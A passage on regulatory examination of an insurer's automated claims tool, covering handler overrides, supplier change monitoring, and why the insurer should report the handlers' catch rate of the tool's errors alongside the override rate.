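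| **A changed result:** the tool proposed denying a $5,000 floor claim, but the handler opened the photographs and paid $4,000 after the deductible | The full decision record | That the case is typical |
| **Last stop:** the claims manager paused automatic water damage payments in April, and the insurer repaid 2,370 households | The time of the pause and the bank payments | That the search found every household |
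| **Supplier:** must give notice before changing its prices | The contract and past notices | That the supplier reported every change |

An examiner can test some of the entries in the last column by speaking to handlers without their manager present. If three handlers independently describe a manager who complains whenever they overrule the tool, the handlers' formal authority to overrule it counts for much less. The supplier's entry is harder to test. In version 7.0, examiners may ask how an insurer learns of material changes at a vendor. Showing the results of running the same test claims through the tool every morning would be a better answer than a contract alone, which is a poor one.

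The insurer should measure the catch rate and show it to the examiner, even though it is the least flattering figure in the file. Without it, neither of them can tell whether the handlers' reviews protect customers. At the error rate assumed earlier, the catch rate means that handlers miss about 1,600 mistakes a year, so the insurer should also show what it is doing to raise the rate. The override rate, which regulators suggest in version 7.0, does not reveal these misses. The insurer's lawyers might prefer to report only the override rate, because a customer who sues could obtain the file and use it to argue that the insurer knew its reviewers missed mistakes. Some states protect voluntary compliance audits from disclosure in lawsuits, within limits, so the insurer should take legal advice before it starts testing.
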